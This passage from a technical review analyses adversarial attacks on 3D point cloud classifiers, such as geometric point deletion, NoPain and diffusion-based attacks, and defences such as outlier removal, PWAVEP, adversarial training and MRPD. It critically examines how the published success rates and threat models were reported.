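Feature 1 identifies edges and corners. A point in the middle of a flat square grid lies at the average of its four neighbours, so the feature is zero. A point at a corner of the grid lies 0.71 grid units from the average of its two neighbours.

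The predicted saliency is a weighted sum of the features, c₁f₁ + … + c₁₄f₁₄. Naderi and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the saliency scores of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN on ModelNet40's training clouds. They kept only the statistically significant coefficients, which dropped features 5 to 7 for all three models, and averaged them over the models. To attack a new cloud, they compute the weighted sum for every point and delete the 100 points with the highest values. This takes 0.06 seconds per cloud, compared with 1.41 seconds for the white-box attack.

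The linear model explains about 94% of the variation in saliency (R²), but it ranks points less well than that suggests. Its 200 highest-ranked points include just over half of the 200 most salient ones, compared with about 20% for a random choice. One likely reason is that Naderi and colleagues fitted the model only to the most salient points in each cloud and then applied it to every point. Some of the agreement is also built in, because distance from the centre is both an input to the model and part of the saliency formula.

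#### Success and transfer

| Victim | White-box, 100 points | Geometric attack, 100 points | Random, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 40.0% | 21.8% | 13.8% |
| PointNet++ | 19.7% | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| DGCNN | 25.5% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| PointConv | 22.0% | 18.1% | 11.0% |

These rates include clouds that the victim model misclassifies without an attack. For PointConv, that is 11.5% of clouds, so the geometric attack adds only 6.6 percentage points and the white-box attack adds 10.5. Deleting 200 points raised the geometric attack's rate on PointConv to 30.1%.

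Naderi and colleagues also fitted the coefficients to one source model at a time and tested them on every victim. Each cell below gives the success rate of deleting the points most salient to the source model, followed by the rate for the linear model fitted to that source.

| Source | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 40.0% / 25.4% | 17.9% / 20.1% | 17.0% / 21.1% | 15.6% / 20.3% |
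| PointNet++ | 14.2% / 17.0% | 19.7% / 17.8% | 12.3% / 17.0% | 10.4% / 15.5% |
| DGCNN | 18.5% / 20.8% | 19.0% / 20.9% | 25.5% / 22.1% | 17.5% / 19.6% |
| PointConv | 11.9% / 16.3% | 12.9% / 16.7% | 15.3% / 17.7% | 22.0% / 21.6% |

The linear model did better than the white-box attack in all twelve transfers between different models, with an average error rate of 18.6% against 15.2%. Deleting the points most salient to PointNet++ left PointConv with an error rate of 10.4%, slightly below its ordinary rate. On PointNet++, coefficients fitted to PointNet or DGCNN were more effective than the white-box attack, so that attack must be well short of the best one possible with gradients.

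#### What "no-box" means here

The attacker needs no classifier once the coefficients have been computed, but computing them takes gradients from three classifiers. Those three are also among the four victims in the first table, so only PointConv was new to the attack. Naderi and colleagues also describe the attack as independent of the data distribution, although they fitted it to training clouds from the same dataset they tested it on.

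The method is closer to a transfer attack whose surrogate model is reduced to fourteen numbers. A model this small cannot capture many details specific to one network, which may be why it transfers better than the full saliency ranking. A stricter no-box attack would fix its rule in advance, for example by deleting the 100 points farthest from the centre. Comparing the two attacks would show how much the classifiers' gradients contribute.

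### NoPain: mixing shapes across a gap

*NoPain* uses an autoencoder to turn shapes into codes, looks for gaps between the codes, and moves the attacked shape's code into a gap. It does not train on any classifier's output.

Suppose each code is a single number. Two stools have the codes −1.2 and −1.0, and two chairs have 1.0 and 1.2. Now draw random noise x evenly between 0 and 1, and assign each value of x to a code so that every code receives an equal share. Optimal transport chooses the assignment that minimises the average squared distance between noise and code. In one dimension, it simply keeps the order:

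| Noise x | Code | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | −1.2 | Stool |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −1.0 | Stool |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.0 | Chair |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.2 | Chair |

The code jumps by 0.2 at x = 0.25, by 2.0 at 0.5 and by 0.2 at 0.75. With more stools and chairs, the small jumps would shrink, but the large one would remain because no shape lies between the two groups. *Mode Collapse and Regularity of Optimal Transportation Maps* (Lei, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in higher dimensions, where the map is discontinuous when the data form separate clusters.

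Real codes have many dimensions, so they cannot be sorted. NoPain instead gives each code yᵢ a plane, ⟨yᵢ, x⟩ + hᵢ, and assigns x to the code whose plane is highest at x. It adjusts the heights hᵢ until all codes receive equal shares. In the example, heights of 0.05, 0, −1 and −1.15 produce the four intervals.

To attack a shape, NoPain draws a noise value x from the region assigned to its code and finds the 11 codes with the next-highest planes. If the angle between the shape's code and one of these neighbours exceeds a threshold τ, NoPain treats the border between them as a gap and mixes the two codes:

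ŷ = (1 − λ) · yᵢ + λ · yₖ

The weights depend on how close x is to the centre of each code's region. In the example, x = 0.45 lies in the second stool's interval, 0.075 from its centre and 0.175 from the centre of the first chair's interval. The stool's code therefore gets a weight of 0.7 and the chair's gets 0.3, which makes the mixed code −0.4. A decoder then turns the mixed code into a point cloud.

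The published formula for the angle gives its cosine, which cannot exceed 1, yet τ is 1.6 on ModelNet40. The formula is presumably missing an inverse cosine, in which case τ is 1.6 radians, or about 92 degrees.

*AE-OT-GAN* (An, Guo et al., 2020) uses a similar mixing method for the opposite purpose in image generation. It mixes only codes that lie close together, so that the results stay out of the gaps and look realistic.

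#### Success, distortion and speed

The table compares NoPain, using a diffusion-based autoencoder, with SI-Adv run on a PointNet++ surrogate. SI-Adv was the strongest of the five earlier attacks in the ModelNet40 test.

| Victim | NoPain, ModelNet40 | SI-Adv, ModelNet40 | NoPain: Chamfer (× 10⁻³) | SI-Adv: Chamfer (× 10⁻³) | NoPain, ShapeNet Part | SI-Adv, ShapeNet Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
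| PointNet | 100.0% | 54.5% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 71.1% | 19.1% |
| PointConv | 82.8% | 69.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 63.3% | 77.2% |
| DGCNN | 88.7% | 67.3% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 75.0% | 18.9% |
| PCT | 85.7% | 91.3% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 53.3% | 26.9% |

The Chamfer distances are for ModelNet40. NoPain did best on three of the four victim classifiers on each dataset, with similar distortion. It took 0.026 seconds per cloud, against 8.9 for SI-Adv, because it needs no optimisation for each cloud. The 0.026 seconds presumably excludes finding the heights, which the attacker does once for the whole dataset.

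The distortion figures call for some caution because they cover only the clouds that fooled the victim, and NoPain sets no limit on how far a point may move. The supplement to *NoPain* calls the changes imperceptible in one place, but says in another that the method cannot guarantee this and that some clouds contain noticeable outliers.

*NoPain* also chose its settings partly by testing on a victim classifier. It measured success on PointNet while varying the number of neighbours and τ, and found the best results with 10 or 11 neighbours. An attacker with no classifier could not tune the attack this way. The choice of τ matters because the best value varies widely between datasets, and *NoPain* uses 0.9 on ShapeNet Part. The 100% success rate on PointNet is therefore the least convincing of the ModelNet40 results. The rates on the other three victims do not seem to depend on tuning for those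 classifiers.

The autoencoder may cause some of the errors by itself. In the supplement, both success and distortion rise with λ, the neighbour's share, but the main results don't include a success rate for λ = 0, where the attack only encodes and decodes the original shape.

### The diffusion attack

Zhao and colleagues also draw on shapes from other classes, but use a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of random noise. The attack has three steps:

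1. Encode guidance clouds from classes other than the attacked object's.
2. Run the reverse diffusion process on the object's cloud, with the guidance codes steering it towards the other class.
3. Limit the change by minimising a distance to the original cloud, first during the diffusion steps and then once more at the end.

The distance used during diffusion is a density-aware version of the Chamfer distance. A point x whose nearest neighbour in the other cloud is d away contributes

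1 − (1/n) · e^(−αd)

where n is the number of points that share that neighbour and α is a constant. A perfect match costs nothing, but two points crowded onto one cost 0.5 each even when d is zero. At the end, the attack minimises the average squared distance between corresponding points, which removes outliers. In a test on chairs, this last step reduced the Hausdorff distance by two-thirds and lowered success only from 73% to 71%.

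#### Whether it uses a classifier

The published loss contains only the two distances to the original cloud, with no classifier score, label or gradient. Zhao and colleagues also state that the attack uses no information from the attacked model. By this description it is a no-box attack, although they call it black-box.

Other passages suggest that the attack does query the victim. The paper says that the attack needs a "query update module" to make the added points more misleading, and that the distance loss conducts "query attacks". The attacker cannot learn whether the victim was fooled from a distance to the original cloud.

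One result is also hard to explain if the attack uses no classifier. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack on PointNet++ grew weaker with fewer optimisation rounds. According to the formula, each round pulls the cloud back towards the original, so fewer rounds should make the attack stronger. The code may contain a term that the formula omits. Even if it doesn't, Zhao and colleagues chose the number of rounds partly by success rate, so they tuned the attack using the victim's output, as *NoPain* did.

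#### Results

On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet++ on 86% of clouds, CurveNet on 87% and PointConv on 86%. Another table lists 94.5% for PointConv, a difference the paper doesn't explain. On three ShapeNet classes, success rates against PointNet++ and CurveNet ranged from 64% to 93%. All these rates include clouds that the victim model misclassifies even without the attack.

The comparison attacks were FGSM, its iterative version (IFGSM) and PGD with a cap of 0.32, none of them designed to transfer. IFGSM computed on PointNet still reached 76% to 78% on the same three victim models, only 8 to 10 points below the diffusion attack.

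The changes are large. Zhao and colleagues report a Hausdorff distance of 0.074, but their formula squares distances, so the farthest point is typically about 0.27 from the original cloud. They report a Chamfer distance of 0.017, whose square root gives a typical displacement of 0.13. They scale their clouds to a unit cube, so if its sides have length 1, these distances are about 27% and 13% of its width. They acknowledge that the attack deforms shapes more than advanced white-box attacks do and takes a long time to run.

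### Do gaps in the data lie near decision boundaries?

NoPain and the diffusion attack both rely on the assumption that a shape between two classes will confuse any classifier. This must be partly true, because a classifier that labels a stool and a chair correctly has to change its label somewhere on a continuous path between them. But the gap contains no training data to determine where the label changes.

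In the one-dimensional example, three classifiers could place their boundaries at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 and all label the four shapes correctly. The mixed code of −0.4 started as a stool, so it fools only the first classifier. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the code to 0.2, which fools the second as well. Fooling all three takes a λ above 0.9, and by then the code is almost that of a chair. This would explain why success rises with λ in *NoPain*'s supplement, even if the classifiers have no special weakness at the gap.

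A jump in the transport map can also occur within a single class. Lei and colleagues found that the map is discontinuous even when the data form a single connected region, if that region is not convex, such as a dumbbell. Armchairs and office chairs could lie on opposite sides of such a jump, and a mixture of the two would still be a chair. NoPain's algorithm does not check whether the neighbouring code belongs to a different class.

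The results partly support the assumption. Four quite different classifiers misclassified most of NoPain's ModelNet40 clouds. This would be unlikely if the classifiers' boundaries were scattered at random across the gaps and the mixtures stayed close to the original shapes. But on ShapeNet Part, PCT resisted nearly half of the attacks.

A direct test would be to decode codes at small intervals along the line between two shapes and record where each classifier changes its label. If the changes cluster at the same point, the classifiers share a boundary. Mixing each shape with a random shape from another class, using the same λ, would show whether finding the gaps by optimal transport helps.

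### Does the altered object keep its original class?

An attack exposes an error only if the original label is still correct. Moving an object towards another class may make that label wrong. If a stool gains a back, for example, "chair" may be the better label. *NoPain* itself describes samples from the gaps as belonging to "mixed categories".

In an example using face images, Lei and colleagues followed a path from a boy with brown eyes to a girl with blue eyes and found, at a discontinuity, a face with one eye of each colour. The face was clearly unrealistic, but a classifier that had to label it "boy" or "girl" could not be called wrong for either choice.

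NoPain's mixtures may also contain more of the neighbour than the example suggests. Shape codes usually have a hundred or more dimensions, and random noise in that many dimensions is almost equally far from the centres of any two regions, so the weighting formula should give each shape close to half of the mixture. The low Chamfer distances suggest that the two shapes are often similar, which limits the visible change but does not determine which class the result belongs to.

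Neither *NoPain* nor Zhao and colleagues report asking people to name the altered objects. Related studies asked different questions:

- *MeshAdv* (2018) asked people to choose between the true class and the attacker's target class, and they chose correctly in 99.3% of trials. The objects were surface meshes with slightly displaced corners or altered textures, which are easier to interpret than bare points.
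- *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) asked 20 people to rate how likely it was that a cloud had been modified. A cloud can look unmodified and still be a different kind of object.
- Wen and colleagues asked which of two altered clouds was closer to the original, so the closer one could still have lost its class.

Indirect evidence suggests that people can still recognise objects after the geometric attack. In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025) showed 55 people rotating ModelNet40 clouds and asked them to pick one of ten names. With a random 80% of the points removed, people were right 86.4% of the time, while DGCNN's accuracy fell to 48.6%. Deleting 100 of 1,024 points removes less than 10%, so most objects should remain recognisable, although a targeted deletion could remove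 the one part that identifies an object, such as the handle of a cup.

People may not cope as well with deformed shapes. Fu and colleagues also rebuilt the clouds from small cubes, which destroyed local detail but roughly preserved the overall shape. With the largest cubes, people named 66.8% of objects correctly, and DGCNN named 74.3%. A person might therefore also misidentify a distorted cloud that fools a classifier.

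The same procedure would work for NoPain and the diffusion attack. Different people would see the original cloud, the cloud after encoding and decoding alone, and the attacked cloud. They could answer with the original class, the guidance class or "neither". The original is needed as a control because people misnamed about 6% of nearly unaltered clouds in Fu and colleagues' second experiment. Researchers could then recalculate the success rate using only the clouds that most people still assign to the original class.

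## How defences change the gap

A defence either alters the cloud before it reaches the classifier or trains the classifier to cope with altered clouds. Published success rates against defended classifiers depend heavily on whether the attacker prepared for the defence. An attacker who computes gradients on the undefended classifier can do worse than one who queries the defended system and sees only its labels.

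### What each defence does to a cloud

Simple random sampling deletes points at random. Ji, Wang and colleagues removed 500 of 1,024 points in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023), so each point had about a 51% chance of surviving. If an attack needs two particular points to produce a wrong label, both survive only about a quarter of the time. An attack that moves hundreds of points loses about half of them and may still work.

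Statistical outlier removal deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. For each point, the filter computes dᵢ, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and removes the point if

dᵢ > μ + α · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud. Ji and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose the points along an edge are 0.04 apart, with μ = 0.04 and σ = 0.01, so the limit is 0.051. A point lifted 0.04 off the edge is 0.057 from both neighbours, and the filter removes it. A point lifted 0.03 is 0.05 away and stays. Sliding a point 0.01 along the edge leaves it 0.03 from one neighbour and 0.05 from the other, so its average is still 0.04 and the filter has no reason to remove it.

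The limit also depends on the attacked cloud. If the attacker scatters every point, μ and σ rise, and the filter allows larger gaps between points. This may be why outlier removal did not help against PGD in one of Ji and colleagues' tests. DGCNN's accuracy on PGD clouds made on PointNet was 19.0% without the filter and 18.0% with it.

DUP-Net removes outliers and then passes the remaining points to an upsampling network, which adds points to fill in the surface. IF-Defense rebuilds the whole object. A network trained on clean shapes estimates the surface from the input cloud, and new points on that surface replace the old ones. Rebuilding should remove scattered noise, but if an attack has bent the whole object, the network may rebuild the bent shape.

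Adversarial training leaves the cloud alone and changes the classifier's weights θ. The developer looks for weights that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J( f_θ(P + δ), y )

In practice, developers use PGD to approximate the maximum. They attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the resulting clouds, which should push its decision boundaries farther from ordinary shapes. Ji and colleagues used PGD with a cap of 0.20. They also tried "hybrid training", which adds clouds with extra points and clouds with missing points.

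### Gradient attacks under defence

Huang and colleagues tested white-box attacks on a defended PointNet. The table shows their success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 99.9% | 12.0% | 12.3% | 94.8% |
| AdvPC | 99.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% | 78.6% |
| GeoA³ | 100.0% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 99.6% |
| SI-Adv | 99.8% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 90.0% |

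Outlier removal nearly stopped 3D-Adv. This attack leaves the cloud just past the decision boundary, so deleting a few important points can restore the correct label. GeoA³, which penalises spikes, succeeded much more often. SI-Adv slides points within the surface, which hardly changes their distances to their neighbours. Adding DUP-Net's upsampler to the filter changed no success rate by more than five percentage points.

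SI-Adv's 97.4% success rate needs an independent check. *PWAVEP* reports that PointNet correctly labelled 63.1% of SI-Adv's clouds after outlier removal, so the attack succeeded on at most 37%. The two tests may have used different filter thresholds. Huang and colleagues also don't state whether SI-Adv's gradients passed through the filter, which would have made the attack much harder to stop.

The results for adversarial training disagree even more. Huang and colleagues report a 94.8% success rate for 3D-Adv on a hardened PointNet, while Tang and colleagues report 5.0%. Tang and colleagues probably computed the clouds on an ordinary PointNet and then tested them on the hardened one, which would be a transfer between two PointNets with different weights. Xiang and colleagues' shifted clouds also rarely fooled a PointNet trained on altered data. The 94.8% presumably comes from an attack that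 used the hardened network's own gradients.

### Attackers who know the defence

When a defence applies a filter d to the point cloud P before the classifier f, the system computes f(d(P)). An attacker who follows the gradient of f(P) is therefore optimising against the wrong function. Such an attacker has white-box access to the classifier but not to the whole system.

An attacker with full access can account for the defence when computing the attack. Outlier removal only selects points, so the attacker can hold the current selection fixed, compute the classifier's gradient on the remaining points, take a step and run the removal again. An upsampler is a neural network, so the attacker can backpropagate through it. Against random removal, the attacker can average the gradient over many random subsets, which favours changes that work regardless of which points are removed.

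In the 2020 study *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun and colleagues tested existing defences against attackers who knew about them. These attacks reached 100% success. 3D-Adv's 12.0% therefore shows how well outlier removal works against an attacker who didn't expect it, not against a white-box attacker.

Adversarial training adds no separate filter that an attacker might overlook, so it allows a cleaner comparison between attackers. In the same 2020 study, an adversarially trained PointNet partly resisted both white-box and label-only attacks, but the white-box attack reduced its accuracy far more.

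### PWAVEP: filtering with wavelets

*PWAVEP* tries to remove small surface changes that outlier removal misses. A graph Fourier pattern extends over the whole object, so filtering one frequency also changes clean regions. The defence instead uses graph wavelets, each of which measures variation at one scale around one point. It has three stages:

1. Compute the wavelet coefficients of the suspect cloud.
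2. Score each point by how strongly its fine-scale coefficients affect the classifier's loss, then add a measure of how unusual its distance to its neighbours is.
3. Delete the top 1% of points, and set the most influential fine-scale coefficient to zero for the next 9%.

For a cloud of 1,024 points, this deletes about 10 points and smooths about 92. The defender has no true label, so the loss uses the classifier's own prediction, which is usually wrong on an attacked cloud.

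The table shows PointNet's accuracy on attacked ModelNet40 clouds. The low-pass filter, a simpler defence, cuts off all high graph frequencies. The GSDA attack alters the frequencies directly.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Low-pass filter | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 0.0% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| GeoA³ | 0.0% | 62.3% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| SI-Adv | 0.0% | 63.1% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
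| GSDA | 0.0% | 69.4% | 78.1% | 76.9% |
| HiT-ADV | 5.3% | 59.6% | 60.1% | 66.5% |

PWAVEP usually did better than the low-pass filter, but on DGCNN the low-pass filter recovered 77.2% of GeoA³'s clouds and PWAVEP 74.5%. PWAVEP lowered accuracy on unaltered clouds by about one percentage point.

The defence relies on the attacker preferring high frequencies. *PWAVEP* supports this by adding equally strong noise to each of ten frequency bands. The Chamfer distance was nearly the same for every band, but the earth mover's distance, which measures how far points must travel to turn one cloud into the other, was smaller for high frequencies. An attacker who wants to keep that distance low should therefore use high frequencies, which roughen the surface, rather than low ones, which bend the object. *PWAVEP* doesn't test AOF, which is designed to perturb low frequencies, or any attack adapted to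 the purifier, although its threat model gives the attacker full access to the classifier. An adapted attack could use low frequencies, or hold the selected points fixed and compute gradients through the wavelet filter.

Defenders can also lack access to the classifier's gradients. The PWAVEP defence normally uses the gradient to find suspicious points. When the defender had to estimate the gradient from queries, accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 percentage points, and by up to 19.0 on PointNet++.

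### Attacks that query the defended system

A query attacker who submits clouds to the defended system gets answers that reflect the defence. The attacker doesn't need to know which filter is in use, because a move that the filter cancels doesn't improve the result, so the attack drops it. Huang and colleagues' results for the score-based version of SI-Adv show that finding moves that survive the filter takes more queries.

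| Defence | PAConv: success | PAConv: queries | SimpleView: success | SimpleView: queries | PointNet: success | PointNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 53.9 | 100.0% | 101.6 | 99.9% | 29.9 |
| Outlier removal | 49.2% | 1,187.6 | 93.3% | 576.0 | 89.7% | 638.9 |
| Random removal, 30% | 75.4% | 651.6 | 51.1% | 1,090.6 | 96.9% | 150.9 |
| Random removal, 50% | 84.4% | 466.1 | 63.7% | 850.0 | 93.6% | 260.1 |

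On PAConv, outlier removal halved the success rate and raised the average number of queries by a factor of 22. Failed attacks probably account for most of that rise, since each one uses about 2,050 queries before it runs out of points. If the average includes failed attacks, successful ones took about 300 queries, five to six times as many as without outlier removal.

The step size may explain much of the damage. Moving one point by 0.32 often leaves it far from its neighbours, so the filter deletes it, and the attacker learns only what happens when that point is missing. The white-box version takes much smaller steps and can build up a change that the filter does not remove.

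Random removal causes a different problem, because two identical queries can return different scores. The attack may keep a useless move because the points removed in the second query happened to favour it. Repeating each query ten times and averaging the scores would help, but it would take ten times as many queries. Removing half of the points instead of 30% made the attack more successful on PAConv and SimpleView, which Huang and colleagues attribute to those classifiers making more mistakes on thinned clouds.

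When outlier removal was used to defend PointNet, this score-based attack succeeded on 89.7% of clouds, a higher rate than 3D-Adv, AdvPC or GeoA³ achieved with white-box access to the classifier. White-box attacks usually do better, but the order was reversed here because the query attack adjusted to the filter and those gradient attacks apparently did not.

#### Label-only attacks and newer filters

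Liu and colleagues tested their label-only attack against the same two kinds of removal and three newer defences. UPP and N2S3D remove noise from the cloud, and the Lattice Point Classifier (LPC) maps the points onto a regular lattice before classifying them. The table compares their attack's success rates with those of SI-Adv's query version.

| Defence | PointNet: label-only | PointNet: SI-Adv | DGCNN: label-only | DGCNN: SI-Adv |
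|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | 93.8% | 89.7% | 88.3% | 72.0% |
| Random removal, 30% | 99.1% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 71.2% |
| Random removal, 50% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 84.5% | 75.2% |
| UPP | 88.1% | 70.4% | 78.2% | 58.3% |
| N2S3D | 91.2% | 65.8% | 85.4% | 50.7% |
| LPC | 89.2% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 65.3% |

The label-only attack did better in every row, though it has access to less of the victim model's output. It also makes far more queries and produces smaller changes, as measured by Hausdorff distance, so an outlier filter has less to remove. Liu and colleagues report no query counts for the defended models, so it is unknown how many more queries the attack needs to overcome each filter.

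Failures under outlier removal are slightly puzzling, because the filter is deterministic and so forms a single fixed classifier with the model it protects. A boundary attack that queries this combination should succeed nearly every time, as it does without the filter. The lower rates suggest either that queries or distortion were limited, or that Liu and colleagues generated the adversarial clouds against the undefended model and filtered them afterwards.

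Liu and colleagues report 94.4% for SI-Adv on PAConv under outlier removal, which also conflicts with the 49.2% in the original paper by Huang and colleagues. The lower rate fits the high query count in Huang and colleagues' test, but the two tests may have used filters of different strengths.

### Transfer attacks against defended victims

Tang and colleagues generated adversarial point clouds using PointNet and tested them on classifiers protected by defences. The table shows CoSA's success rates on ModelNet40 with perturbations capped at 0.18.

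| Victim | No defence | Random removal | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 97.7% | 95.2% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 23.5% |
| DGCNN | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.2% | 54.7% | 30.1% |
| PCT | 48.8% | 53.2% | 35.1% | 36.5% | 20.1% |
| PointMamba | 62.7% | 65.8% | 55.9% | 53.2% | 29.2% |

Without a defence, CoSA fooled PointNet, the network it was computed on, 43 percentage points more often than DGCNN. With outlier removal, it fooled DGCNN 13 percentage points more often than PointNet. PointNet's maxima often come from points at the edge of a shape, and the filter may have removed some of the points that produced the wrong label. DGCNN's errors apparently depended less on those points. CFG still fooled PointNet more often than DGCNN with the filter in place (57.8% against 41.1%).

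Only adversarial training greatly reduced transfer to all three other architectures. It cut CoSA's success rate against DGCNN from 55.1% to 30.1%. Some of the remaining errors may have little to do with the attack, since even 3D-Adv, which rarely transfers, had a 7.0% success rate against the adversarially trained DGCNN. On ScanObjectNN, CoSA's success rate against the adversarially trained DGCNN was 36.7%.

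Defences can therefore make the white-box advantage seem to disappear, but the attacker in these tests used gradients from the undefended PointNet. An attacker with full access to the filtered or hardened PointNet could design a new attack against that system, and the success rate of that attack should be compared with that of transfer attacks.

### What a transfer-only test can establish

Ji and colleagues criticise earlier work for concentrating on white-box attacks, because real attackers may have no access to a model's parameters. In their benchmark, they assume that attackers don't know the defence, can't alter the training data and can make a limited number of queries. However, all eleven attacks in their main comparison are transferred from a PointNet surrogate.

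Across eight victim models, average accuracy under attack was 67.1% with no defence, 75.2% with outlier removal, 78.4% with IF-Defense and 79.4% with hybrid training. Combining all three defences raised it to 83.5%. These averages include many attacks that hardly transferred even to undefended models, which raises the figure for every defence. Against 3D-Adv, for example, every undefended model kept at least 85.6% accuracy.

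Some of the hybrid training results also look unreliable. For PCT, CurveNet and two other recent classifiers, the benchmark lists identical accuracies for hybrid training and IF-Defense under both KNN and AdvPC. On the four older classifiers, hybrid training worked well against PGD, with accuracies between 77% and 81%, but PGD was one of the attacks used in training.

Criticising threat models as unrealistic is fair if the aim is to estimate the risk from outsiders. A transfer test measures that risk for a particular surrogate and set of attacks. It can also prove that a defence fails, since any cloud that fools the defended model is a counterexample. But passing the test shows only that the defence works against the clouds tested. Its test accuracy is an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attack, which may be much lower.

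#### A fixed set of attacked clouds

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a defence called MRPD in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*. It adds a few learned vectors, called prompts, to a point cloud model that compares shapes with text descriptions. During training, the model learns to match the features of three "teachers": an image encoder that receives depth views of the object, a stronger point cloud model and a text encoder. The model learns from a teacher on a given cloud only if the correct class is among that teacher's top predictions. After training, the developer discards the teachers and keeps the prompts. Gu and colleagues present this as an alternative to relying on adversarial examples, but they train the prompts on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked clouds.

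For the black-box test, they attacked an ordinary PointNet++, saved the resulting clouds and tested every defence on them. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40. The last column comes from their separate white-box test.

| Attack | PointNet++ (surrogate) | Adversarial training, saved clouds | MRPD, saved clouds | MRPD, white-box test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
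| PGD | 89.8% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| 200 points removed | 88.6% | 77.7% | 83.5% | 78.3% |
| Points added, Chamfer penalty | 52.3% | 63.9% | 73.1% | 81.4% |
| 3D-Adv | 48.8% | 74.0% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Points added, Hausdorff penalty | 34.9% | 44.7% | 54.6% | 68.3% |
| AdvPC | 3.8% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| AOF | 1.5% | 38.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% |
| KNN | 0.1% | 82.1% | 84.5% | 87.9% |

The PGD clouds only reduced the accuracy of the surrogate PointNet++ they were made on from 92.1% to 89.8%, so MRPD's 89.6% on the same clouds is weak evidence of robustness. AdvPC, AOF and KNN are a better test because they reduced the surrogate's accuracy to below 4%. Averaged over these three attacks, adversarial training reached 49.8% and MRPD 49.1%, although MRPD led by 3.3 points over all eight attacks. On ScanObjectNN, MRPD still led on the three strong attacks, with 55.2% against 51.7% for adversarial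 training.

In six of the eight attacks, MRPD was less accurate on the saved, transferred clouds than on the supposedly white-box ones, which indicates a problem with the white-box test. A white-box attacker could also submit the saved clouds, so MRPD's accuracy under the strongest white-box attack is at most 26.4%, its result on the AdvPC clouds. The 72.6% average that Gu and colleagues report for white-box attacks therefore greatly overstates MRPD's robustness. They may have computed the white-box clouds on the model before adding the prompts, or used attacks too weak for the defended model.

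Black-box attackers can also prepare for a defence. An attacker who suspects outlier removal, a standard step, can put the same filter in front of the surrogate and compute the gradient through both. The transfer tests by Tang, Ji and Gu and their colleagues all used undefended surrogates, so they did not measure how well a filter works against a black-box attacker who expects it.
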